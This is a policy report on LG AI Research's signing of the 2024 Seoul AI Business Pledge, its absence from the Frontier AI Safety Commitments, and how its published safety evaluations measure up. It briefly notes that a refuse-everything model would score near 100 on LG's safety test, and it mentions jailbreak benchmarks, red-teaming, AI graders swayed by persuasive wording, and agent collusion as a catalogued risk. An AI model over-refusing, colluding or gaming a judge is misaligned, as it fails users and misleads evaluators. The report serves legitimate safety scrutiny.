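# LG AI Research and the company pledges of the May 2024 AI Seoul Summit

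## The two company pledges made in Seoul and what each one asks

LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of South Korea's LG group, signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge (the Business Pledge), a voluntary statement on safety, innovation and inclusion that 14 companies announced on 22 May 2024. The laboratory is not on the published list of signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Frontier Commitments), a voluntary agreement from the day before. Those signatories promised, among other things, to publish how they will handle severe risks from their most capable models.

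Both documents came out of the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the UK hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first such summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired an online session of national leaders on the first day, and the two countries' technology ministers chaired a session for their counterparts on the second. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), which treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. This agenda was wider than Bletchley's, which was about safety. The Frontier Commitments share Bletchley's narrower focus and deal with severe risks, while the Business Pledge follows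 the wider agenda and takes its three headings from the Declaration. The pledge's signatories announced it at the AI Global Forum, a side event in Seoul on the second day, where the South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called it a "voluntary commitment", as reported in The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*.

LG set up LG AI Research on 7 December 2020 to do AI research for the whole group. LG (2020) placed it under the LG Management Development Institute, with a budget of about 200 billion won over three years and 16 affiliates taking part, including LG Electronics, LG Chem and the phone operator LG U+. Its early tasks included predicting battery life and finding candidate drugs. Its first large model, EXAONE, came out in 2021 and had 300 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. LG explains the name as short for "Expert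 AI for Everyone", but in a letter to the US senator Mark Warner on 4 June 2024, shortly after the summit, LG AI Research (2024) wrote that it offered its generative models only to LG affiliates and selected partners.

Two of the laboratory's leaders took part in the Forum, according to LG AI Research's *LG and UNESCO to Create an AI Ethics Platform Together*. Bae Kyunghoon, then the laboratory's head, joined the discussion of the Business Pledge. Honglak Lee, its chief scientist, sat on a safety panel that covered topics from privacy and jobs to existential threats from advanced AI. Since July 2025, Bae has been South Korea's minister of science and ICT, the post Lee Jong-ho held when the companies announced the Business Pledge.

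### The Frontier Commitments

The main duty of each of the original 16 signatories was to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a company's public account of how it will assess severe risks from its most capable models, which risks it will not accept, and what it will do if they arise. Eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three "outcomes", specify what the company must determine. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents.

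The first outcome is risk management. The company first assesses a model's risks across its life cycle, including before release. It then sets thresholds, the levels of severe risk that it declares intolerable unless mitigated, explains how it chose them, and gives specific examples of situations that would cross them. It also describes how it will keep risk below the thresholds, such as by changing the model's behaviour or guarding the files that contain an unreleased model. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue developing or deploying it only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

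The word "threshold" can sound more numerical than it usually is. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the point at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), a comparison by the research non-profit METR, quotes it among the thresholds of nine companies. The threshold describes a capability in words, and somebody at the company has to decide when a model has it.

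The second outcome is accountability. Companies assign roles and enough resources to keep the promises above, and they keep their internal governance under review. The third is transparency. Companies report publicly on implementation, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and they share further detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its framework, so a company could apparently comply by explaining that no outsiders take part.

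Alongside the eight paragraphs, the signatories affirm existing good practices, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), publicly reporting what a model can and cannot do, and helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images. All of this applies only to "frontier AI", which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

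### The Business Pledge

The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) has no such limit on the models it covers, and much of it expresses support for broad values, which is hard to check. Wang, Huang and colleagues had a similar problem with eight voluntary promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), they split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' public documents for evidence on each. Splitting the Business Pledge in a similar way gives thirteen promises that an outsider can at least try to check.

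Six come from the first heading, on responsible development and use:

1. Continue research that supports responsible development, reduces risks and allows robust evaluation of a model's capabilities and safety.
2. Put in place an internal risk policy that finds and evaluates vulnerabilities and risks.
3. Under the same policy, feed the results of internal evaluations into the model's life cycle, and consider outside results, such as those of an AI safety institute (a public body that studies and tests the safety of AI models).
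4. Monitor AI safety incidents and respond to them.
5. Strengthen cooperation with AI safety institutes, governments, universities and civil society, including on international standards and on sharing good practice in safety testing and red-teaming.
6. Work towards methods such as watermarking that let users identify AI-generated content, and pursue measures against its use for disinformation.

Promises 2, 3 and 4 share one sentence in the original, but they need separate answers because a company can keep an excellent catalogue of risks and still have no procedure for when something goes wrong. It can also test a model thoroughly and release it unchanged.

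The second heading is sustainable development and innovation:

7. Keep investing in state-of-the-art models and systems.
8. Collaborate with small firms and startups, for instance through joint projects, funding or technical advice.
9. Work with traditional industries to bring AI into them.
10. Educate and train AI professionals, and build networks between universities and industry.

The third is access to the benefits of AI:

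11. Join international efforts to build up the capacity to develop and use AI, with support for universities and research laboratories, so that developing countries gain opportunities too.
12. Launch AI services that make daily life easier, especially for socially vulnerable groups.
13. Develop AI solutions to social problems and global challenges, alone or with partners.

LG would presumably have kept promises 7 and 9 without signing anything. LG AI Research exists to develop models for the group's factories and laboratories, and *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models* (Nam, 2026) describes a product line for manufacturing, science and finance that would count as cooperation with traditional industry under any interpretation. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether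 it changed anything. Promises 3, 4 and 12 are more informative by that test, since each could require time or money that a company might prefer to spend elsewhere.

### How the two documents compare

| | Frontier Commitments | Business Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Severe risks from frontier models | AI products and services generally, plus investment, training and access |
| Precision | Thresholds, mitigations, and a halt if mitigations fail | General aims, often with optional examples |
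| Deadline | The next summit, in France in early 2025 | None |
| Publication duty | A safety framework, with public updates when the approach changes | None |
| Verification | Public transparency and fuller disclosure to trusted bodies; no appointed reviewer | No reviewer and no procedure |

The Business Pledge is the less precise of the two, partly because it uses "where appropriate" three times and the verb "endeavor" twice. Signatories will consider evaluations by bodies "like an AI Safety Institute, where appropriate", but no one else is responsible for deciding what is appropriate, so a company could ignore every outside evaluation and say that none was. On watermarking, they will "work towards the development of methodologies where appropriate". A company could meet this commitment by deciding that such work isn't appropriate, or by running a research project that never reaches a product.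 Signatories also promise to "endeavor to implement appropriate safeguards" to respect applicable law, but a promise to try adds little when the law already binds them.

The Frontier Commitments also contain hedges. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times, qualifying risk assessment before and during training, the use of evaluation results, government input on thresholds and the sharing of confidential detail. It does not qualify the duties to publish a framework and set thresholds, or the promise to halt.

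A deadline also lets outsiders name the companies that miss it. Twenty companies had joined the Frontier Commitments by December 2025, and METR counted twelve with a published framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats the other eight as having failed to honour their commitment. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only six with nothing published, and notes that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had issued a framework for on-device AI. Whether those two met the commitment is debatable. Nobody could draw up an equivalent list for the Business Pledge, because it sets no date by which signatories should produce anything.

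In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" around the most important decisions, including whether to pause development, and they note that Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, with a long public explanation. The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do, so a firm with a thin document may manage risk better than its score suggests. Still, the frameworks are vague in a way that the central promises of the Frontier Commitments were not. Stelling and colleagues also point to a California law under which a large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million for each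 violation of its own framework.

Wang and colleagues conclude that voluntary commitments should be precise, target particular companies or a particular part of the AI supply chain, and allow the public to verify them. The Frontier Commitments do reasonably well on the first two and partly meet the third. The Business Pledge does badly on all three, with identical clauses for OpenAI, the phone operator KT and the design-software company Adobe. The White House promises had no monitoring mechanism either, and the 16 companies scored 53% on average. A zero in that study means that the search did not find enough public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. The same caution applies to LG, because the Business Pledge did not require it to publish its evidence.

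The Business Pledge refers to the Frontier Commitments, but it is hard to read it as obliging LG to publish the safety framework they require. Its signatories "recognize" the Frontier Commitments, along with a UN resolution and the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, and promise to work for responsible development "in line with these initiatives". If recognition carried all the duties of the Frontier Commitments, the separate list of companies agreeing to them would have had little purpose, and "in line with" is loose wording for a duty with a deadline. It is fair to ask whether LG's practice has moved in the direction of the Frontier Commitments, but not to call the absence of a framework a breach of the Business Pledge.

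BSA (2024), a software trade group with members among the signatories, welcomed the Business Pledge for building on the Hiroshima process and the work of the UN, and for the value it places on "widespread and inclusive access" to the benefits of AI. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, an article from DeepLearning.AI (2024), the education company of the computer scientist Andrew Ng, reported approvingly that talks at the Forum gave at least as much attention to innovation as to "hypothetical risks". A better argument for the pledge is that it covers more than a text on severe risks from frontier models could. Such a text does almost nothing for a startup that needs technical help or a university without computing power, and it doesn't apply to companies that never build a frontier model, several of which signed the Business Pledge. The pledge could have been more specific without becoming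 narrower, for example by committing signatories to report each year how many startups they had advised or which services they had launched for vulnerable groups.

For LG, the coverage argument was stronger in 2024, when the company supplied its models to affiliates and a few partners, than it is now. In July 2026 it released K-EXAONE 2.0, with 750 billion parameters, under a licence that permits commercial use, as 권 and 서 (2026) report in *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개*. In November it opened an improved version, K-EXAONE 2.5, to outside developers free of charge. Whether these are frontier models is arguable, since the November results compare K-EXAONE 2.5 with two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3, but not with the strongest American ones. However, Lim Woo-hyung, the laboratory's co-head, told 황 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*, that the laboratory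 aims to have an EXAONE model with frontier-level performance by January 2027. Such a model would fall under the definition in the Frontier Commitments.

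## Which pledges LG AI Research signed, and who joined later

The two Seoul documents have separate lists of signatories. The annex to the Business Pledge, in the text from the AI Seoul Summit website, lists LG AI Research among the 14 original signatories. The UK government's announcement of 21 May 2024 lists the 16 original signatories of the Frontier Commitments, and no LG company is among them. LG Electronics and LG U+ are on neither list, so LG AI Research was the only part of LG to sign a pledge in Seoul under its own name.

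| | Original signatories | Later additions |
|---|---|---|
| Both documents | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics | None |
| Business Pledge only | Adobe, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Salesforce, SK Telecom | Cisco (13 August 2024) |
| Frontier Commitments only | Amazon, G42, Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, NVIDIA (7 February 2025) |

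LG was one of six South Korean companies that signed the Business Pledge. Like most of them, it did not sign the Frontier Commitments; only Naver and Samsung signed both. Of the eight foreign companies that signed the Business Pledge, all but Adobe and Salesforce also signed the Frontier Commitments.

News reports are a poor substitute for the signatory lists, because many readers learned of both pledges from a single story. The Taipei Times opened its report with companies promising to "minimize risks", introduced the Business Pledge together with "a new round of safety commitments" from the day before, and then described the promise about intolerable risks. A careful reader can tell the two days apart, but the story includes neither list, and all the signatories it names (Samsung, Google and OpenAI) signed both documents. A reader who already knew that LG had signed something in Seoul could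 easily assume it had also made the promise on thresholds.

Even a report on the Business Pledge alone can mislead. The Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'* gives the number of companies as 14 but names only 13, leaving out Adobe. Its text also calls the pledge the "Seoul Corporate Pledge" and mentions the Seoul Declaration, which governments adopted and companies did not sign. LG AI Research's own report on the summit agrees with the lists, mentioning the Business Pledge and no other company pledge.

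### Changes since May 2024

Cisco is the only later addition to the Business Pledge in a copy of the annex that the University of Tokyo's database of international documents held in December 2025. The UK government added further organisations to the Frontier Commitments on 7 February 2025. As of June 2026, this was the only change since publication logged on its web page for the commitments.

The log entry doesn't name the organisations. The same day, MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chip designer NVIDIA, the Californian startup Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Two other records support this. AGORA collected its copy of the Frontier Commitments in September 2024, when the list still had the original 16 names, and METR tracks 20 companies, including the same four newcomers but not LG.

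These lists can't rule out that LG signed after June 2026 or made an unpublished agreement. The UK government might also be slow to record a new member, since it has changed the page only once. Still, a company that joins a public commitment has good reason to announce it, and LG has publicized its other work on AI ethics.

LG could also have signed something at a later summit. The main text of the Paris summit in February 2025 was a declaration with about 60 endorsements, according to *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the next summit by the consultancy The Asia Group. LG had planned to present early results in Paris from an ethics course it was making with UNESCO. It is unconfirmed whether LG also signed a company statement there, because neither of the Seoul lists would include one.

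There is better evidence about New Delhi. On 19 February 2026, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as voluntary agreements with Indian companies and global frontier developers. The Asia Group names eleven of the companies, but not LG. Its list is unofficial and may be incomplete, since it introduces the names with "including" and lists Anthropic twice. LG did attend the summit, where the laboratory's head of strategy, Youchul Kim, presented K-AUT, LG's list of 226 AI risks. Digital Today's *LG unveils Korean version of universal AI risk taxonomy* describes the presentation but mentions no company commitment.

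The companies that signed in New Delhi promised that by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, they would publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI. They also promised to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures. They did not promise to set thresholds for severe risks or to stop development, so a signature in New Delhi would not have made up for the missing one in Seoul.

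LG did join one narrower agreement, the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. Kim confirmed this in the letter to Senator Warner, which answered nine questions about how LG was carrying out the accord (LG AI Research, 2024). Much of the accord had little relevance to LG, because the company ran no social media platform and, Kim wrote, South Korean election law prevented it from working with candidates on campaigns that used AI. The law also banned realistic AI-generated campaign material in the 90 days before a vote, with prison terms of up to seven years. Kim said LG was "fully committed" to helping build a global database for preventing the misuse of AI-generated content, and described its research on watermarks and detection. The accord covered only one kind of misuse in one year, so it has no bearing on whether LG owed a safety framework.

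### Whether the Business Pledge binds LG to the Frontier Commitments

LG did not explain its absence from the Frontier Commitments in its report on the summit or in the letter to Warner. The UK government described the 16 signatories as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world" but did not explain how it and South Korea had decided whom to approach. Without a statement from LG or one of the hosts, it is unclear whether LG declined to sign or the hosts never asked it.

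The Business Pledge's phrase "in line with" is loose, but the argument that it ties LG to the Frontier Commitments has some merit. The commitments had come out a day earlier, so LG presumably knew what it was recognising. The relevant sentence also begins "We will work to ensure", so the reference to the commitments is part of a promise.

However, the sentence applies equally to the Hiroshima code of conduct and to a resolution of the UN General Assembly. If it bound LG to every duty in the Frontier Commitments, it should also bind LG to everything in the other two, and much of a UN resolution consists of requests to governments that no company could carry out. In the rest of the Business Pledge, signatories promise to have internal policies for finding and managing risks, which would be an odd thing to add if they already owed the public a framework with thresholds and a promise to halt.

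Others' treatment of the two lists supports the same conclusion. In February 2025, the UK government added four companies that had not signed the Business Pledge and none of those that had signed only the Business Pledge. METR doesn't count LG, Kakao or Adobe among the companies that are late with a framework, though all three would be late if recognition were enough.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. If LG released a model that it believed posed a severe risk it could not reduce, it would be hard to call that responsible development in line with the Frontier Commitments. The phrase therefore puts some limit on what LG may do, at least in an extreme case, but it doesn't oblige LG to publish thresholds in advance. Without published thresholds, outsiders would struggle to hold LG to that limit because they couldn't easily tell that it had crossed a threshold.

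### What the absence meant in practice

LG therefore had not committed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, whatever it has chosen to publish about safety since. How much the public lost depends on what LG would have produced if it had signed, and the two South Korean companies that did sign are the closest comparison.

Naver is one of METR's twelve publishers, and its framework covers loss of control over AI and misuse such as the making of biochemical weapons. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR compared the twelve documents on nine elements and found five of them in Naver's:

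- safeguards on deployed models
- conditions for halting deployment
- a schedule for evaluations
- arrangements for accountability
- a procedure for updating the policy

METR did not find capability thresholds, security measures for model weights, conditions for halting development, or a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests in Naver's framework. Thresholds and the promise to halt are the core of the Frontier Commitments. Naver may set its limits in a form METR does not class as a capability threshold, but its framework looks less complete than those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have all nine elements.

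Samsung's framework covers only models that run on phones or other appliances, so METR doesn't count it. By METR's count, the two South Korean companies that signed had produced one framework between them, with about half of the usual contents. Of the eight companies that signed both Seoul documents, all but IBM and Samsung had published frameworks. If LG had signed, it would probably have published something, but a detailed framework was far from certain.

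METR had already counted the same twelve companies in March 2025, a month after the deadline, so no company that was late then had caught up by December. This suggests that the deadline mattered as it approached but that missing it had few consequences. It also seems less likely that LG avoided much pressure by staying off the list, since Mistral AI and Zhipu AI were on it and published nothing in that time.

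The December figure may be out of date. California law now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which gives some companies a stronger reason to write one than the Seoul promise did. Companies that already have frameworks also keep revising them. METR's *Published company policies* has five versions of Anthropic's policy from February 2026 onwards, the latest numbered 3.4. If LG had written a framework for the Paris summit, it would need checking against LG's current models, the first of which came out almost a year after the summit.

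### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Since January 2026, LG has also been subject to the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI. A legal duty to manage severe risks would make LG's absence from a voluntary list less important, but the Act imposes a similar duty only for very large models.

*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an overview by the law firm Cooley, describes additional safety obligations for operators of "high-performance" AI, meaning systems above a computing threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to the US International Trade Administration, these operators may have to identify, assess and mitigate risks and maintain a system for managing them. The agency also lists other criteria, including the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact, so a large training run alone might not be enough to trigger the duties.

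Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second, but this must be a mistake. Operations per second measure a computer's speed, while the International Trade Administration refers to training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The difference matters when applying the rule to EXAONE.

The model's size allows a rough estimate. LG AI Research's *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology* gives K-EXAONE, released in January 2026, a total of 236 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. For each token (a word or part of a word), K-EXAONE uses eight of its 128 experts, plus one that is always on, so about 23 billion parameters are active.

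A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter for each token of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For K-EXAONE, this comes to 138 billion operations per token. To reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, LG would have needed to train it on roughly 725 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model from December 2024, used about 15 trillion. With that many tokens, K-EXAONE would have needed about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the threshold. The rule leaves out reinforcement learning after the main training, but including it would have to multiply the total many times over to reach the threshold.

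It is harder to tell whether K-EXAONE 2.0 crossed the training-compute threshold, because LG AI Research's announcement gives neither the number of active parameters nor the training compute. If about a tenth of the model's 750 billion parameters are active, as in the first K-EXAONE, LG would have needed some 220 trillion training tokens to cross the threshold. That also seems unlikely, though a larger active share would reduce the number of tokens needed. The frontier-level model LG plans for January 2027 could come closer, depending on how LG trains it.

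So the part of the Act that most resembles the Frontier Commitments probably does not apply to the K-EXAONE models LG has released so far. Even if it did, a duty to assess and reduce risks is less specific than a promise to publish thresholds and to stop when mitigation fails.

LG is more likely to fall under the Act's separate rules on "high-impact" AI, which depend on how people use a system rather than the size of its training run. Cooley defines this as AI that significantly affects human life, safety or fundamental rights. LG AI Research reports that South Korea's interior ministry has chosen EXAONE 4.5, a smaller LG model that handles images as well as text, to analyse more than 39,000 public safety reports a day, and that the food and drug ministry uses it to help review new medicines. Both uses could plausibly qualify. If they do, the Stimson Center explains, the business responsible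 would have to post on its website its risk mitigation plans, its measures for protecting users and contact details for the people in charge. These disclosures would cover the risks of a particular service, not those of LG's most capable models.

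## Checking the safety promises against what LG has published

Most of the evidence on the pledge's six safety promises comes from the annual accountability report in which LG AI Research describes how it applies its AI ethics principles. The latest edition, LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026), came out on 19 February 2026 and covers the previous year. It does not mention the Business Pledge. An appendix matches LG's activities, article by article, to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and South Korea's national guidelines, both of which are older than the pledge. Any match between an LG activity and a clause of the pledge is therefore the reader's inference, not a claim by LG.

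It is reasonable to call a promise documented if a published source describes a specific action, taken after 22 May 2024, that fits the promise's wording. If the action covers only part of the wording, the promise is partly documented. If no such action turns up, the verdict is "nothing found", because LG may have acted without publishing anything. Most of the evidence comes from LG, so it also matters who checked it.

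Even if LG's published practices match the pledge, that doesn't show the pledge changed them. LG announced its ethics principles in August 2022, including one that committed it to measuring and responding to potential risks. Its first accountability report came out in January 2024, four months before the summit. In *"Accountability Report on AI Ethics" Released, Highlighting a Year of Progress*, LG AI Research said it had compared its practice with UNESCO's recommendation, including the part on ethical impact assessments. That recommendation is a more likely source of LG's own assessment than anything companies signed in Seoul. It is unconfirmed whether the February 2025 edition, the first after the summit, mentions the pledge.

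### Research and internal governance

The promise to continue safety research is the easiest to check, because conference reviewers outside LG assessed the papers. One paper from 2025 is about video models that mistake a boxing move in a library for a scene in a boxing arena. Another showed that AI graders gave wrong maths answers up to 8% more marks on average when the answers included persuasive language, such as a claim to follow an already validated method. Most of this research concerns reliability rather than severe risks, but the clause is broad enough to cover it.

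For the promise of an internal risk policy, the main evidence is the AI ethics impact assessment, which LG has run since 2024. It has five steps:

1. The project team completes a survey about the project, which gives a first estimate of its risk.
2. The team describes concrete ways in which the data, the model, the wider system or the effects on people could cause problems.
3. It chooses a measure to reduce each risk.
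4. It ranks the measures from P0 (highest priority) to P3 (optional) and gives each one an owner and a deadline.
5. When the project ends, LG checks whether the team carried out each measure and records the result.

In 2025 LG assessed about 60 projects and identified 219 potential risks. Teams completed 82% of the planned fixes, up from 81% the year before, a rise too small to show much. At that rate, about 39 of the 219 risks would remain open. LG AI Research attributes the unfinished work mainly to postponed projects and to fixes that teams moved into later phases or follow-up projects. It doesn't give the completion rate by priority, so it's unclear whether the open fixes were optional improvements or P0 risks.

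For the previous year, Asia Business Daily's *LG Presents AI Technology Enhancing Data Reliability at 'Paris AI Summit'* reported that LG had identified and addressed 229 potential risks across 70 projects. But LG's later account indicates that teams completed 81% of that year's fixes, which would leave roughly a fifth outstanding. For 2025, IEEE Standards Association's *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities* gives the same totals as the accountability report, but it isn't an independent source because the figures are also LG's.

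Most of the risks were ones that any careful software company might find. Data problems, including unrepresentative data, copyright and poor preparation, made up 60%. Another 14% concerned unclear responsibilities, up from 8% a year earlier, an increase LG links to its growing number of outside partnerships. These findings are good evidence of a working internal process, but they provide little evidence about whether LG looks for dangerous capabilities in its strongest models.

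LG also published criticism from its staff, which makes its account more believable. It interviewed nine employees in March and April 2025, and separately asked researchers who had done an assessment for their views on it. Many found the process useful, and one compared it to insurance. But researchers complained of ambiguous questions with too few examples, and one employee hoped the assessment could become a practical tool "rather than just a formality to complete". Others asked whether LG's standards went further than the law required. In response, LG plans to split the assessment from 2026 into stricter reviews for high-risk projects and lighter ones for the rest. That seems sensible as long as the first survey sorts projects correctly.

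In 2025 LG also set up an AI Safety task force of specialists in ethics, policy, model research, guardrails and services. It is responsible for making EXAONE models and the ChatEXAONE service safer and for maintaining LG's list of risks. The task force sits below an AI Ethics Office and an AI Ethics Committee. The committee is made up of LG executives and makes the final decisions. As LG describes it, the committee has no outside members.

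### K-AUT and KGC-Safety

LG's evaluations start from K-AUT, the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy, which sorts its 226 risks into four domains:

- Universal Human Values has 55 risks, such as encouraging self-harm.
- Social Safety has 75, including misinformation and help with crime.
- Korean Sensitivity has 60, on subjects such as relations with North Korea and disputed history.
- Future Risk has 36, including collusion between AI agents.

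LG wrote five criteria for each risk, and an answer that fails any one of them counts as inappropriate. The printed list reaches 226 risks only by including "Biased Political Expression" twice with the same description, which is a minor error. The mix of risks matters more because the Korean Sensitivity domain covers ridicule of ancestral rites and one-sided attacks on the alliance with the United States, so "safe" partly means acceptable under South Korean law and social norms.

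LG staff and outside specialist organisations use K-AUT for red-teaming in six languages. LG adds newly discovered risks to K-AUT and trains EXAONE on the failures. This fits the promise to feed evaluation results back into a model's life cycle, although LG does not name the outside organisations or say how many failures they found.

To measure the result, LG built KGC-Safety, a test of 2,260 items, ten for each K-AUT risk. Of these, 904 are plain questions and the rest involve adversarial prompts, longer conversations or several languages, according to *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026). One item suggests that North Korean defectors aren't really citizens and asks how the law should treat them differently. An answer fails if it denies their equal constitutional rights. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini uses the criteria to mark each answer safe or unsafe, and the score is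 the percentage of safe answers.

LG also ran WildJailbreak, a public test of resistance to harmful prompts that researchers outside LG designed. Higher is safer in both columns:

| Model, in reasoning mode | KGC-Safety | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 96.1 | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 92.5 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 66.2 | 85.5 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 58.0 | 62.8 |

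K-EXAONE's score on KGC-Safety falls to 88.4 with reasoning switched off. Digital Today reported an average of 97.83 over the four domains, but the domain scores in the technical report average 95.9, so the newspaper's number probably comes from a different run or version of the test.

A developer's own test can be useful because it shows which risks the developer thought about and can track progress between models. LG deserves some credit for publishing the 58.0 for EXAONE 4.0, a model it released only six months before K-EXAONE. The rise to 96.1 is large, and results on WildJailbreak also improved.

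LG AI Research presents KGC-Safety under the heading "Independent Validation", but the test is not independent, because LG chose the risks, wrote the criteria and trained K-EXAONE on failures from red-teaming with the same list of risks. That training could give the model an advantage even if it included none of the test items. On WildJailbreak, gpt-oss-120b beats K-EXAONE by eight points. On KGC-Safety, K-EXAONE leads gpt-oss-120b by 3.6 points, but only by about 2 without the Korean Sensitivity items.

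The total score also doesn't show which answers were unsafe. Each risk has ten items and every item counts equally, so mocking ancestral rites lowers a model's score as much as helping with a biological weapon. A score of 96.1 means about 88 unsafe answers. K-AUT has one risk for biological weapons and another for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a total of 20 items. K-EXAONE could have failed all 20 and still scored 96.1. There is no sign that it did, but LG reports results only by domain.

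KGC-Safety measures only whether answers are safe, so a model that refused every question would presumably score close to 100. LG's own finding about AI graders is also a reason to be cautious about any test that uses an AI judge, although the same judge marked all five models.

### Outside tests of EXAONE models

The best outside evidence comes from *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute. The researchers tested 14 models, including K-EXAONE, on 1,235 harmful requests about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive security information. Each request had a harmless counterpart to detect models that refuse too much. The researchers compared English and Korean versions of the requests. For requests that named particular places or institutions, they also compared American and South Korean settings.

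Three AI judges checked each answer against a list of up to seven harmful elements. Unlike KGC-Safety, the scoring gave more weight to more dangerous content:

risk of an answer = weights of the harmful elements found ÷ weights of all the elements on the list

The weights ran from 1 for generic information to 3 for content such as instructions for making a weapon usable, and a safe refusal scored zero. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk scores, followed by GPT-5.2, o4-mini and the Korean model Solar Open. K-EXAONE scored notably higher, as did DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and two other Korean models.

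Lee and colleagues advise caution in ranking the Korean models, because they had refined the harmful requests by trying them on American models. If anything, that should have made the American models look less safe. When the setting changed from American to South Korean, K-EXAONE's risk score fell by 12 points, the largest drop of any model. LG's training on Korean risks might explain this, but the study didn't test that.

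LG has since used the benchmark itself. The model card for K-EXAONE 2.0, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, gives these scores, where higher is safer:

| Model | KGC-Safety | ROK-FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 99.8 | 89.5 |
| K-EXAONE | 96.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 92.0 | 86.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.8 | 47.6 |

The first K-EXAONE scored 96.1 on KGC-Safety, LG's own test, but 60.9 on ROK-FORTRESS, which outsiders designed. ROK-FORTRESS may be harder, since all its harmful requests are adversarial, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.1 scored slightly higher on it than on KGC-Safety. The first K-EXAONE scored higher than both Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1 on KGC-Safety but lower than both on ROK-FORTRESS. Anyone who had relied on KGC-Safety alone would have had far too good an impression of the model's safety.

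K-EXAONE 2.0's score of 89.5 is a big improvement and suggests that LG took the outside benchmark seriously, which is what the pledge means by considering outside results. The score still needs an outside check, because part of the benchmark is public, so LG could have prepared for it, and the study by Lee and colleagues came out before K-EXAONE 2.0. When LG announced the model, LG AI Research averaged the two test scores to get 94.6, which is less informative than either score.

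### Safety institutes, AI-generated content and incidents

LG's cooperation with AI safety institutes consists mostly of meetings. In 2025 LG AI Research presented its practices at a forum of the South Korean institute in Seoul and at a workshop of the Japanese institute in Tokyo. It also lists the South Korean institute's AI safety consortium among its domestic activities. The pledge includes cooperation on sharing good practice, so these activities count toward it. LG Electronics, which didn't sign the pledge, signed a formal agreement with the South Korean institute in June 2025. None of this shows that the institute tested an EXAONE model before its release.

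LG AI Research has also worked with the engineering association IEEE, which gave an ethics certificate to LG Electronics' ThinQ On home hub in September 2025. LG AI Research carried out the main assessment of its sister company's product, and IEEE then reviewed it. The certificate covers privacy, bias and similar matters in one home device, so it has little bearing on EXAONE.

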